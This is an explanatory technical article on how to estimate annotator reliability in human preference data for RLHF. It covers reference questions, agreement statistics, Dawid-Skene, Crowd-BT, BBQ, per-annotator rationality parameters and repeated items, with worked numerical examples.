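# Using Annotator Reliability Estimates to Audit Human Feedback Collection

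## How human feedback is collected, and what annotator reliability means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it mostly for language models, which produce text in response to a written prompt. Many of the qualities they want in an answer, such as tact or the right level of detail, are hard to define with rules but much easier to recognise when comparing two answers. The people who make these judgements are called annotators, and they include both paid workers and ordinary users of the system.

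Annotators differ in how carefully they read, how much they know and what they consider a good answer. A reliability estimate is a number, or a set of numbers, that a team computes from one annotator's judgements to describe the quality of those judgements. There are four common kinds, and an annotator can score well on one and badly on another. A team therefore needs to know which kind it is using before it discards anyone's work or rewrites its instructions.

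### From recruitment to a trained model

InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT, is an old but well documented case. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe hiring about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data company. Candidates took a screening test that measured how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups and how well they spotted harmful outputs. Those who passed went through onboarding, worked from detailed written instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

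Developers can also buy human feedback from a vendor. Lambert (2025) describes the process in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, revised in September 2026. The buyer and vendor sign a contract and agree on a long document of instructions that covers priorities and corner cases. Labels then arrive in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a contract of about $500,000. The first weeks are for calibration, and buyers expect to discard a larger share of the labels from those weeks. Lambert adds that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, although AI-generated data has replaced human data in much of the rest of the pipeline.

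What counts as an error depends on the instructions annotators receive. If a company asks them to apply a rubric, a label that misapplies it is wrong. But *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset, Community Alignment, for which 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India gave their own opinions rather than following an external rubric. In that dataset, an annotator whose label differs from everyone else's may still have followed the instructions.

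Annotators usually work on comparisons, in which they read a prompt with two responses and state which response they prefer. Each recorded preference is a label. Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons in bulk by having annotators rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so nine responses yield 36. Comparisons from the same ranking are far from independent. When the researchers shuffled them into the dataset as separate items, the model overfit after a single pass through the data. This dependence also matters when measuring annotator reliability, because 36 labels from one ranking provide much less evidence about an annotator than 36 labels on unrelated prompts.

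The labels go into a reward model, a second model that learns to give each response a score, its reward. The standard link between rewards and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent, and a lead of 3 gives 95 percent. Training searches for the rewards that make the recorded labels most probable. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the labels determine only differences in reward, so adding ten to every score leaves every probability unchanged.

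The formula has no term for the annotator, so a label from someone at the end of a long shift counts as much as one from a well-rested specialist. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) observe in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that reward learning typically assumes feedback comes from a single source, though in practice it comes from many people.

In the last stage, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more probable. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because it would otherwise learn to exploit flaws in the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the language model itself. It defines a response's reward by how much more probable the response is under the current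 model than under a frozen earlier copy. DPO therefore trains on the labels in one stage instead of the two used in RLHF, and annotators' mistakes directly affect the language model.

### A running example

Suppose a company hires 200 annotators to label 20,000 comparisons. Three annotators label each comparison, which makes 60,000 labels, or 300 per person. Overlap, the share of items that more than one annotator labels, is 100 percent. The company also mixes 15 reference questions, which many platforms call gold questions, into each person's work. These are questions whose answers the company agreed on in advance.

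Each annotator in this design labels 300 comparisons, more than in some real collections (the median annotator in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* completed 67). The company can compare those 300 labels with 600 labels from other people, but it has little data for comparing two particular annotators. The 200 annotators form 19,900 possible pairs, and the 20,000 comparisons produce 60,000 cases of two annotators labeling the same comparison, so under random assignment any two people share about three comparisons. The company also cannot check whether annotators repeat their own answers unless it adds repeats, because no one sees the same comparison twice.

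### Four meanings of reliability

Reference accuracy is the share of reference questions that an annotator gets right. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that many platforms test annotators on such questions by default, but that good questions are costly and sometimes do not exist. For *HPSv3* (2025), a project on preferences between images, 20 professional artists labelled 600 pairs, and new annotators had to judge at least 16 of 20 pairs from that set correctly before they could start. The artists reached an 80 percent "convergence rate". If that means how often they agreed, the pass mark equals the artists' own rate of agreement.

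Peer agreement is how often an annotator's labels match those of others on the same items. It needs overlap and no agreed answers.

Self-consistency is how often an annotator gives the same label when the same item returns. It can be low. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines PRISM, a public dataset in which people score chatbot responses from 0 to 100. One annotator saw the same exchange three times, "Hello" followed by a stock greeting, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. In 136 of 683 pairs of near-identical items scored by the same person, the scores differed by 15 points or more. Most of these pairs were not exact repeats, so part of the variation may reflect real differences between the items.

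The rationality parameter, β, says how sharply an annotator's choices follow the difference in reward between two responses. It enters the Bradley-Terry formula as a multiplier:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

At β = 0, the annotator's choice is random. A larger β makes the better response more likely to win, and so does a larger difference in reward. Shejole and colleagues let β range from −1 to 1, where 1 represents an ideal annotator and −1 an adversary with reversed preferences. The label probabilities depend only on the product of β and the reward difference, so doubling every reward and halving every β leaves them unchanged. The researchers therefore hold the spread of the rewards fixed while they estimate the rewards and β. A β of 0.5 is meaningful only in comparison with other β values from the same fit.

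An annotator can score well on reference questions and still have a low rationality parameter, β. Most reference questions are easy because their writers need an answer that nobody disputes. If the reward difference on such a question is 6, an annotator with β = 0.5 gets it right 95 percent of the time. On an ordinary comparison with a difference of 1, the same annotator picks the better response 62 percent of the time, against 73 percent for someone with β = 1.

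An annotator can likewise have high peer agreement and low reference accuracy. Lambert warns of biases in preference data, including verbosity. An annotator who always picks the longer response will agree closely with their peers if most of them share the habit, but will fail every reference question on which the shorter response is correct.

Annotators can have high self-consistency but low agreement with their peers. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each may apply their own reading consistently, so showing them the same items again would not reveal the disagreement.

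An annotator with a high β can still have low self-consistency if the repeated items are near ties. Suppose each answer is independent of the last. With β = 1 and a reward difference of 0.1, an annotator picks the better response 52 percent of the time and gives the same label twice only half the time. An annotator with β = 0.5 whose repeated items have a reward difference of 4 will match their earlier answer 79 percent of the time, and so will seem more consistent despite the lower β.

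Peer agreement and self-consistency are more useful together than apart. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) considers a comparison on which labels split evenly between A and B. Every annotator might be choosing at random, or half might always prefer A and half always prefer B. Two labels from different people disagree half the time in either case, but two labels from the same person disagree half the time if annotators choose at random and never if their preferences are fixed. In the paper's model, the rate of disagreement between people minus the rate within a person exactly measures the lasting variation in what different annotators tend to prefer. The proof assumes that annotators have stable types and that repeated answers are otherwise independent. The independence assumption would fail if people remembered their first answer, and the paper tests the result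 only on synthetic data. Still, an auditor needs repeated labels, and a code linking each label to a person, to distinguish the two cases.

### Agreement corrected for chance

Raw agreement flatters annotators whenever one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two annotators, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

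Here p_o is the observed share of items on which the two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each answered at random in their usual proportions. Suppose two annotators sort 100 responses into harmful and harmless, each marks 10 as harmful, and they agree on 82. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so κ = 0, which means they agree no more often than they would by answering at random in those proportions. The InstructGPT annotators agreed with each other less often, 72.6 percent of the time, but if chance agreement on those preferences was one half, their kappa was higher, at about 0.45.

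Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of annotators, to missing labels and to scales with more than two points. It equals 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the disagreement observed within items and D_e is the disagreement expected if the same labels were assigned to items at random. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It suits the running example, where a different group of three annotators labels nearly every comparison. *Value Imprint* (2024) reports an alpha of 0.85 for five researchers who labelled 6,501 items from a public RLHF dataset, after several rounds of discussion about how to apply the categories. Few vendors prepare their annotators that thoroughly, so 0.85 is a poor benchmark for them.

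Teams often cite such a figure as proof that their labels are sound. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, warn that datasets above the usual thresholds can still give misleading results when the labels are used to score a classifier. The figure is even less useful for judging individual annotators. Suppose every comparison in the running example has a right answer and annotators err independently. If all 200 annotators are right 84 percent of the time, any two agree on about 73 percent of comparisons. If instead 20 of them click at random and the other 180 are right 88 percent of the time, average agreement is still about 73 percent, even though the pool now contains 6,000 worthless labels.

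For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired a separate group of annotators from the same vendors without giving them the screening test. These annotators agreed with one another 77.3 percent of the time, more often than those who had passed the test. The screening may still have been useful, since it tested for sensitivity to harm and to other people's preferences, but the agreement rate could not have shown its effect.

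### Correcting data and auditing a process

A team can use estimates of each annotator's reliability to correct the data or to audit how it was collected. Correcting the data involves deciding which labels to trust. For example, *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) jointly estimates each annotator's reliability and the preference hidden behind annotators' conflicting labels, then gives more weight to the more consistent training signals. In an audit, the team investigates why labels went wrong and what to change in the collection process.

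Suppose the company in the running example finds 20 annotators with low reference accuracy. Correction gives their 6,000 labels less weight, which probably improves this dataset. An auditor would want to know what the 20 have in common. Perhaps they all joined in the third week, after the vendor cut its training session short. Restoring the full session would help everyone who joins later avoid the same mistakes, which reweighting would not do.

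The cause may well lie outside the annotators. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that changing the interface and people's training shifted the preferences they expressed, even though the underlying reward stayed the same. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude or downweight labels that don't reflect a preference, but would revise the question when annotators interpret a criterion differently.

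A single number is often enough to correct feedback data, but not to audit how it was collected. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that a fitted β can approximate many systematic biases, and that fitting it improves the inferred rewards. But an auditor can't tell from a low β alone whether an annotator clicked randomly or had a consistent bias, since either may produce the same estimate.

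When feedback is collected in weekly batches, an audit can in principle find a fault in week two early enough to change how weeks three to six are run. Events after delivery are harder to trace. Lambert notes that outsiders have few tools for checking whether a finished model behaves as the instructions to its annotators specified, because companies keep most of this work private.

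## Estimating how reliable each annotator is

A team can estimate an annotator's reliability by asking questions with known answers, comparing annotators with one another, fitting a statistical model of how people choose between responses, or asking the same annotator the same question twice. These methods need different data, and the team has to plan for them before it collects any labels, because reference questions, repeats and overlap between annotators are hard to add afterwards.

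### Reference questions

A team writes reference questions by having several experts independently label a set of comparisons and keeping the ones they agree on. In the running example, someone who answers 12 of the 15 reference questions correctly has a reference accuracy of 80 percent. A person clicking at random would do that well only about 2 percent of the time, so a pass mark of 12 would catch nearly all random clickers. The test is much worse at ranking careful annotators, because one more mistake lowers the score to 73 percent.

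The method assumes that annotators treat reference questions like any others, but they will stop doing so once they learn to recognise them. It also assumes that accuracy on reference questions carries over to the rest of the work, which is doubtful for preferences because reference questions tend to be easy.

Because experts are expensive, *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) suggests using the majority choice as the correct answer when more than ten annotators have judged a pair and at least 90 percent of them agree. The running example has only three labels per comparison, so no comparison would qualify. Even with enough labels, a score based on these answers would measure agreement with other annotators, including any biases they share. If most of them prefer longer responses, the "correct" answers will favour length, and the few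 annotators who don't share that preference will score lower.

### Users who compare two unequal models

Ordinary users also provide labels when ChatGPT occasionally shows them two responses to the same query and asks which is better. OpenAI can't easily add reference questions to these conversations, because users write their own prompts, and it can't require anyone to answer twice. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) addresses this by drawing the two responses from a stronger and a weaker model. An attentive user should then pick the stronger model's response at a predictable rate, even though no single comparison has a known answer.

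Let μ be the rate at which careful judges prefer the stronger model's response. Let t be a user's attentiveness, which is 0 for someone who tosses a coin and 1 for someone who chooses as the careful judges do. Then:

P(user picks the stronger model's response) = 1/2 + t × (μ − 1/2)

Cai and Li assume that μ is known and is the same for every user. They suggest estimating it from a few tens of comparisons labelled by engineers or language experts. If the experts prefer the stronger model 70 percent of the time, a user who prefers it 62 percent of the time has an attentiveness of (0.62 − 0.5) / (0.70 − 0.5) = 0.6.

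Most users give few labels, so Cai and Li first estimate how attentiveness varies across the whole population, then use each person's labels to estimate how attentive that person is. In the simplest version, users are either fully attentive or choose at random. Suppose half are of each type, and an attentive user picks the stronger model with probability μ = 0.7. A user who picks the stronger model in 14 of 20 comparisons then has an 84 percent chance of being attentive, and one who picks it in 10 of 20 has a 15 percent chance. This works only if the models differ enough. If μ were 0.55, an attentive user would pick the stronger model about 11 times in 20, and that result would raise the probability of attentiveness only from 50 to 52.5 percent.

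If μ is unknown, the labels alone are not enough to estimate it. A user with an attentiveness of 1 picks the stronger model 60 percent of the time when μ = 0.6, and so does a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 when μ = 1. Cai and Li propose using outside knowledge. For instance, knowing that the stronger model wins no more than 70 percent of comparisons rules out μ = 1.

The assumption that μ is the same for everyone can also fail. Someone who only asks for simple sums will usually see two equally good responses, and will look inattentive however carefully they choose. Cai and Li propose grouping users with similar prompts or adding the prompts to the model. Neither would help with a user who looks inattentive because they knowingly prefer the weaker model's terse style.

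### Working out accuracy from agreement

Without known answers, a team can still check annotators against one another. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 20 of the 200 annotators click at random and the other 180 are right 88 percent of the time. A random clicker matches other people's labels 50 percent of the time, while a careful annotator matches them 76 percent of the time. Measuring agreement separately for each person therefore reveals the random clickers, whom the average across the pool hid.

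Smaller differences are harder to interpret, because peer agreement depends on the peers' accuracy as well as the annotator's. An annotator who is right 90 percent of the time, working among peers who are right 70 percent of the time, agrees with them on 66 percent of comparisons. The figure is also 66 percent when the annotator is right 70 percent of the time and the peers are right 90 percent of the time.

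Comparing several pairs of annotators at once removes this ambiguity. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, A or B, and that each annotator has a single accuracy that applies to all comparisons. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, call this the one-coin model, since each annotator in effect flips one biased coin per item. Two annotators with accuracies p and q agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, their agreement rate is:

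a = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Doubling both sides and subtracting 1 gives a simpler form:

2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

The quantity 2p − 1 is 0 for a guesser and 1 for someone who is always right. Now take three annotators. Maya and Noah agree on 74 percent of comparisons, Maya and Otto on 66 percent, and Noah and Otto on 62 percent. The values of 2a − 1 are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve Maya and dividing by the one that doesn't leaves the square of her 2p − 1:

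0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

Her 2p − 1 is therefore 0.8, so her accuracy is 0.9. Noah's 2p − 1 is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6, so his accuracy is 0.8. Otto's is 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4, so his accuracy is 0.7. We can calculate all three accuracies without knowing any of the right answers.

The calculation needs at least three annotators, because two provide only one equation with two unknowns. The team also has to assume that most annotators do better than chance, because accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would produce the same agreement rates as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

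The team can use these accuracies to weigh conflicting labels. Suppose Maya prefers A, Noah and Otto prefer B, and A and B were equally likely to be right beforehand. If A is right, Maya is right and the other two are wrong, so the probability of getting these labels is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054. If B is right, Maya is wrong and the other two are right, so the probability is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056. The probability that A is right is therefore 0.054 / (0.054 + 0.056), or about 0.49. Counting votes equally would have put it at one third. If Otto's accuracy were 0.65 instead of 0.7, Maya's vote would outweigh the other two.

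### The Dawid-Skene model

The company in the running example can't do this calculation for each pair of annotators, because any two share only about three comparisons. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved a version of this problem for patient records, where observers make mistakes and the true entry may be unavailable. Their method compares each annotator's labels with an estimate of the right answer to every item, so it can use all 300 of a person's labels, regardless of who else labelled the same comparisons.

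Dawid and Skene replace the single accuracy with a confusion matrix, a table giving the probability of each label an annotator may record for each possible true answer. Here is a confusion matrix for an annotator who leans toward the response on the left of the screen:

| | Left response is better | Right response is better |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator records "left" | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Annotator records "right" | 0.05 | 0.60 |

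If the better response appears equally often on each side, this annotator is right 77.5 percent of the time. The one-coin model would treat this annotator the same as one with equal accuracy and no lean. The confusion matrix separates the two, and it also shows how much weight to give each of the leaning annotator's labels. A "left" from this person is weak evidence, since it is only 2.4 times as likely when the left response is better as when the right one is, while a "right" is 12 times as likely when the right response is better.

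Nobody knows the true answers, so the model adds up the probability of the labels under each answer that could be true. Write Aₘ(l | k) for the probability that annotator m records label l when the true answer is k. Write d(k) for the share of items whose true answer is k, and yₙₘ for the label that annotator m gave item n. The likelihood, which is the probability of all the recorded labels, is:

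L = ∏ₙ Σₖ d(k) ∏ₘ Aₘ(yₙₘ | k)

The outer product runs over the items, the sum over the possible true answers, and the inner product over the annotators who labelled item n. Multiplying the annotators' probabilities is justified only if they err independently given the true answer.

The best confusion matrices are those that make L as large as possible, but no formula gives them directly. Dawid and Skene find them with expectation-maximisation (EM), an algorithm that alternates between two easier problems. In the expectation step, it holds the confusion matrices fixed and computes the probability that each item's true answer is k:

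wₙ(k) = d(k) ∏ₘ Aₘ(yₙₘ | k) / Σⱼ d(j) ∏ₘ Aₘ(yₙₘ | j)

This is the calculation that gave 0.49 for Maya's vote, extended to any number of annotators and answers. In the maximisation step, the algorithm holds those probabilities fixed and recomputes the confusion matrices by counting:

Aₘ(l | k) = (sum of wₙ(k) over the items that m labelled l) / (sum of wₙ(k) over all the items that m labelled)

The algorithm also resets d(k) to the average of wₙ(k) over all items. An item that is 30 percent likely to have the true answer A counts as 0.3 of an A item and 0.7 of a B item. The algorithm repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

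For example, given their accuracies, Maya, Noah and Otto would be expected to all agree on 510 of 1,000 comparisons, with Maya outvoted on 110, Noah on 150 and Otto on 230. If the algorithm starts by treating the majority as right, it estimates Maya's accuracy as 0.89, Noah's as 0.85 and Otto's as 0.77. The estimates for Noah and Otto are too high because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority.

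For simplicity, this example keeps the one-coin model and even odds between A and B. In the next expectation step, these accuracies give Maya a 30 percent chance of being right when the other two outvote her, compared with zero under the majority rule. The maximisation step then lowers the three accuracies to 0.88, 0.82 and 0.72. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure", and further rounds bring the accuracies slowly toward 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

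Ibrahim and colleagues note that expectation-maximization (EM) guarantees only a local optimum, a solution that no small change can improve, and that reaching the best solution depends on a good starting point. If the starting estimates put most annotators below 50 percent accuracy, EM can end with every answer reversed. Majority voting is a reasonable starting point if most annotators do better than chance. A few reference questions also help, because the team can fix their true answers in the expectation step and let EM estimate the rest.

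The number of quantities to estimate can be a bigger problem. Each annotator's confusion matrix has two free probabilities for a choice between two answers, but 20 for a five-point rating, so 200 annotators would require 4,000. An annotator who gave 300 ratings would provide an average of 15 per free probability, and far fewer for ratings that rarely occur. Ibrahim and colleagues describe two simplifications, the one-coin model and a model that has a separate accuracy for each true answer but does not distinguish between wrong labels.

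Other methods besides EM can fit such a model. Some extend the calculation for Maya, Noah and Otto, which used only agreement rates, to large groups. Ibrahim and colleagues describe one, called a spectral method, that estimates the true answers from the main pattern in a table of all the labels. Its original form requires every annotator to label every item, which in the running example would take 4 million labels, compared with the 60,000 the company buys. Later versions allow for missing labels.

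Every fitting method estimates annotators' accuracy from their agreement with each other. If most annotators make the same mistake, the model will treat it as the true answer.

### Crowd-BT

In the Dawid-Skene model, each annotator has one confusion matrix that applies to every item. That suits records with a definite answer, but comparisons range from near ties to obvious choices. An annotator who happened to get many near ties would agree with others less often and so look less reliable. Ibrahim and colleagues describe extensions that add a difficulty term for each item. For comparisons, the Bradley-Terry formula already contains such a term, the difference in reward, since a small difference makes the choice hard.

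Chen and colleagues put the annotator into that formula. Their model, Crowd-BT, gives each annotator a quality η (the Greek letter eta), the probability of agreeing with the true preference:

P(annotator records A) = η × σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − η) × σ(r(B) − r(A))

When η = 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. When η = 0.5, the probability is one half regardless of the rewards, so labels from an annotator who clicks at random have no effect on the estimated rewards. When η = 0, the annotator reverses every preference, perhaps after misreading the scale, and the model flips the labels back and uses them to estimate the rewards. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (2016) describes this type of model as combining Dawid-Skene and Bradley-Terry.

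A little algebra turns the formula into something familiar:

P(annotator records A) = 1/2 + (2η − 1) × (σ(r(A) − r(B)) − 1/2)

This has the same form as the formula for ordinary users, with 2η − 1 in place of attentiveness and the Bradley-Terry probability in place of μ. Crowd-BT needs no expert estimate of μ because it estimates the probability for each comparison from other people's labels.

Chen and colleagues also fit their model by alternating between two steps. They start with every η at 1 and find the rewards that best explain the labels. Then they hold those rewards fixed, find the best η for each annotator, and repeat both steps. They recommend using a few reference questions to set the initial η when bad annotators may outnumber good ones.

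They tested the effect of the starting values of η in simulations with 100 items, 100 annotators and 4,000 labels, and scored each method by the share of item pairs it put in the right order. When the average η was 0.67, plain Bradley-Terry got 80 percent of pairs right and Crowd-BT got 87 percent. When the average η was 0.33, plain Bradley-Terry got 17 percent right, and Crowd-BT with every η starting at 1 got 11 percent. Starting each η at the annotator's accuracy on five reference pairs raised Crowd-BT's score to 90 percent.

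In a second set of simulations, the correlation between estimated and true η was about 0.95 or higher. That is encouraging for an auditor, who cares more about the annotators than the ranking. But the simulated annotators made mistakes at the same rate on every pair, however close the two items were. Real annotators struggle with near ties, which makes it harder to tell a good annotator from a poor one.

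The paper's test on people gives a weaker result. Chen and colleagues asked 624 annotators which of two texts was harder to read and collected 12,728 comparisons among 491 documents with known reading levels. At the best setting tried, Crowd-BT ordered 69.8 percent of document pairs correctly, against 68.2 percent for plain Bradley-Terry. Crowd-BT rated about half of the annotators as perfect, although annotators averaged only about 20 comparisons each. The test checked the ranking of documents and had no independent measure of annotator reliability, so it can't show whether those ratings were right.

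Crowd-BT is also difficult to use for human feedback on language models because each response may appear in very few comparisons. Each document in the reading test appeared in about 52 comparisons, while each response in the running example appears in only one, with three labels. If all three annotators prefer A, the likelihood keeps rising as the estimated reward difference grows, so no finite estimate maximizes it. Chen and colleagues prevent this by adding an imaginary item that every real item beats once and loses to once, but the estimated difference still depends on three labels. A company would do better to replace the separate scores with a reward model. Because a reward model computes rewards from the text, labels for one prompt can improve its estimates for similar prompts. Some methods for training language models on preferences estimate annotator reliability in this way during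 training.

### Judging or guessing

*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2025) presents a successor called BBQ. In BBQ, an annotator judges a comparison by the Bradley-Terry formula with probability t and flips a coin otherwise. This t is the same as attentiveness in the user model, and it equals Crowd-BT's 2η − 1 when η is at least 0.5. Because t cannot be negative, BBQ cannot make use of an annotator who reverses every preference.

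BBQ uses EM, and its expectation step produces a number that an auditor can look at directly. For each label, it computes the probability that the annotator was judging and not guessing:

(t × y) / (t × y + (1 − t) / 2)

Here y is the Bradley-Terry probability of the choice the annotator made. If an annotator with t = 0.8 picks a response with a 90 percent chance of winning under the model, the probability that they were judging is 88 percent. If they pick the other response, it falls to 44 percent. If both responses are equally likely to win, it stays at 80 percent, so the choice provides no evidence about attentiveness.

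The maximisation step sets the new t to the average of these probabilities over the annotator's labels, after adding some imaginary labels to stabilise the estimate. Suppose the team adds ten imaginary labels with an average of 0.8. An annotator whose ten real labels average 0.4 gets a t of 0.6, while one with 300 real labels and the same average gets 0.41. Pulling an estimate based on few labels toward the average of all annotators is called shrinkage.

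Each round of EM either improves the fit to the data or leaves it unchanged. Aczel and colleagues say the usual fitting method for Crowd-BT lacks this guarantee. They report more robust rankings than plain Bradley-Terry produces when annotators are noisy. They disclose that two of the paper's three authors worked for Mabyduck, a company that sells evaluations of this kind.

### An individual β for each annotator

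The rationality parameter, β, describes a different kind of unreliability. An annotator with a low β makes mistakes mostly when the responses are close in quality, whereas an inattentive annotator in the models above can make mistakes on any comparison, however easy.

An annotator who discriminates poorly and one who sometimes guesses can look the same on ordinary comparisons. At a reward difference of 1, an annotator with β = 0.5 and an annotator with β = 1 who guesses on half of the comparisons both pick the better response 62 percent of the time. At a reward difference of 6, the first is right 95 percent of the time and the second only 75 percent. An auditor who wants to distinguish poor attention from poor discrimination should therefore look at mistakes on easy comparisons, where reference questions are also most useful.

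To estimate β, start from how often an annotator prefers A to B on one pair. If that probability is P, the Bradley-Terry formula with β gives:

β × (r(A) − r(B)) = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose one annotator prefers A 88 percent of the time and another prefers A 62 percent of the time on the same pair. The right-hand side is 1.99 for the first person and 0.49 for the second. The reward difference is the same for both, so it cancels when we divide, and the ratio of their β values is about 4. The two values remain unknown because they depend on the reward difference. They are about 1 and 0.25 if the difference is 2, but about 4 and 1 if it is 0.5.

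In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) prove this result and add that estimates for different annotators share a scale as long as they come from the same pair. In a simulation with true β values of 0.01 and 1, they scaled the larger estimate to 1 and found a mean squared error of 0.061. They call the procedure accurate on this evidence, but the square root of that error is roughly 0.25, on a scale where the two annotators were about 1 apart. Estimates this precise can separate a guesser from a good annotator, but not two good annotators from each other.

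In an ordinary collection, no annotator judges the same pair often enough to give a stable estimate of P, so a team has to combine many pairs. It can fit a reward model with every β set to 1, then find the β for each annotator that best predicts their labels from the reward differences. It then rescales the β values to average 1, refits the rewards using them, and repeats. Using the same rewards for everyone puts the estimates on one scale, but it assumes that annotators share one idea of what a good response is. An annotator with firm but unusual preferences will get a low β because the shared rewards predict their choices badly.

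The same idea has a longer history in statistics. In Thurstone's 1927 model, a person compares two true scores, each blurred by random noise. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (2019) gives each annotator a separate noise level, and more noise has the same effect as a smaller β. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) includes models of this type and Crowd-BT among its baselines, and explains that they give little weight to an annotator whose parameter is close to zero.

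Freedman and colleagues don't let β fall below zero, so an annotator who reverses every preference would get the same estimate as one who clicks at random. An auditor would then miss a simple misunderstanding of the instructions. Chen and colleagues made this objection to an earlier model with a noise level for each annotator, and it is one reason they chose η. Shejole and colleagues solve the same problem by letting β take negative values.

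### Repeated items

Measuring self-consistency requires each annotator to repeat some comparisons, but it doesn't require agreed answers or overlap between annotators. In the running example, 30 repeats per person would add 6,000 labels, or 10 percent more work.

The agreement formula from the one-coin model applies to one person's two answers as well. Suppose an annotator gives their usual answer with probability P on each of the repeated comparisons, and the second answer is independent of the first. The repeat rate r, the share of labels that stay the same, then satisfies:

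2r − 1 = (2P − 1)²

A repeat rate of 82 percent implies that P, the probability that an annotator gives their own usual answer, is 0.9. That usual answer may be wrong. An annotator who always picks the longer response will have a repeat rate of 100 percent, whether or not those responses are better.

Even good annotators often reverse themselves on near ties, so a reliability estimate depends heavily on which comparisons are repeated. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), which studies language models as judges, argues that these reversals tend to average out over many comparisons, while errors on pairs that are far apart in quality distort the ranking. The argument depends only on the Bradley-Terry formula, so it should hold for people to the extent that the formula describes their choices.

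Suppose a team repeats comparisons with a reward difference of 3. An annotator with β = 1 will give the same label both times in 91 percent of cases, and one with β = 0.25 will do so in 56 percent. The two annotators would be almost equally consistent on near ties, so the team should use its first estimates of the rewards to choose clear comparisons to repeat.

Swapping the two responses on the second showing makes the test more informative. An annotator who always clicks the left-hand response will repeat every preference when the order stays the same and reverse every preference when it changes. Repeating some comparisons in the original order and others in the swapped order would distinguish this habit from random clicking, which gives a repeat rate of 50 percent in either order.

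A longer interval between the two showings makes annotators less likely to remember their first answer, but it also gives them more time to change their minds for good reasons, such as having learned something about the topic.

### Data requirements and what each method measures

| Method | Data the team needs | Sense of reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Reference questions | Comparisons with agreed answers, mixed into each annotator's work | Reference accuracy |
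| Two-model comparison for users | Responses from two models, an expert estimate of how often the stronger one wins, and several labels per user | Reference accuracy, measured as an average over many comparisons |
| One-coin model | Overlap among at least three annotators, most of them better than chance | Peer agreement, converted into one accuracy per annotator |
| Dawid-Skene | Overlap, and enough labels per annotator to fill a confusion matrix | Peer agreement, converted into a probability for each kind of error |
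| Crowd-BT and BBQ | Comparisons connected by shared items or by a reward model | Peer agreement, adjusted for how close the two responses are |
| Individual β | Estimated rewards on a fixed scale, and comparisons with a range of reward differences | Rationality parameter, relative to other annotators in the same fit |
| Repeated items | The same comparisons shown twice to the same person, preferably clear ones | Self-consistency |

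## How far a reliability estimate can be trusted

A reliability estimate can be wrong in two ways. The team may have too few labels, so chance pushes the estimate up or down. Or several different descriptions of the annotators may predict exactly the same labels, and then even unlimited data couldn't show which description is true. Statisticians call a quantity "identified" if unlimited data would leave only one possible value for it.

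### One annotator, then two

One annotator's labels fit a continuous range of error rates. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) shows this with figures like these. Suppose an annotator prefers the left-hand response in 65 percent of comparisons. They might be right 80 percent of the time, with the left-hand response better in 75 percent of comparisons, or right 90 percent of the time, with the left-hand response better in 69 percent. Another thousand labels would only confirm the 65 percent, which fits both cases.

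Difficulty creates the same ambiguity, because the labels depend only on the product of β and the reward difference. A noisy annotator judging clear comparisons can produce the same pattern of labels as a more reliable one judging near ties. Repeating items would not distinguish them, because both annotators would match their own earlier labels equally often. The team needs reference questions or other people's labels to tell whether the annotator is noisy or the comparisons are hard.

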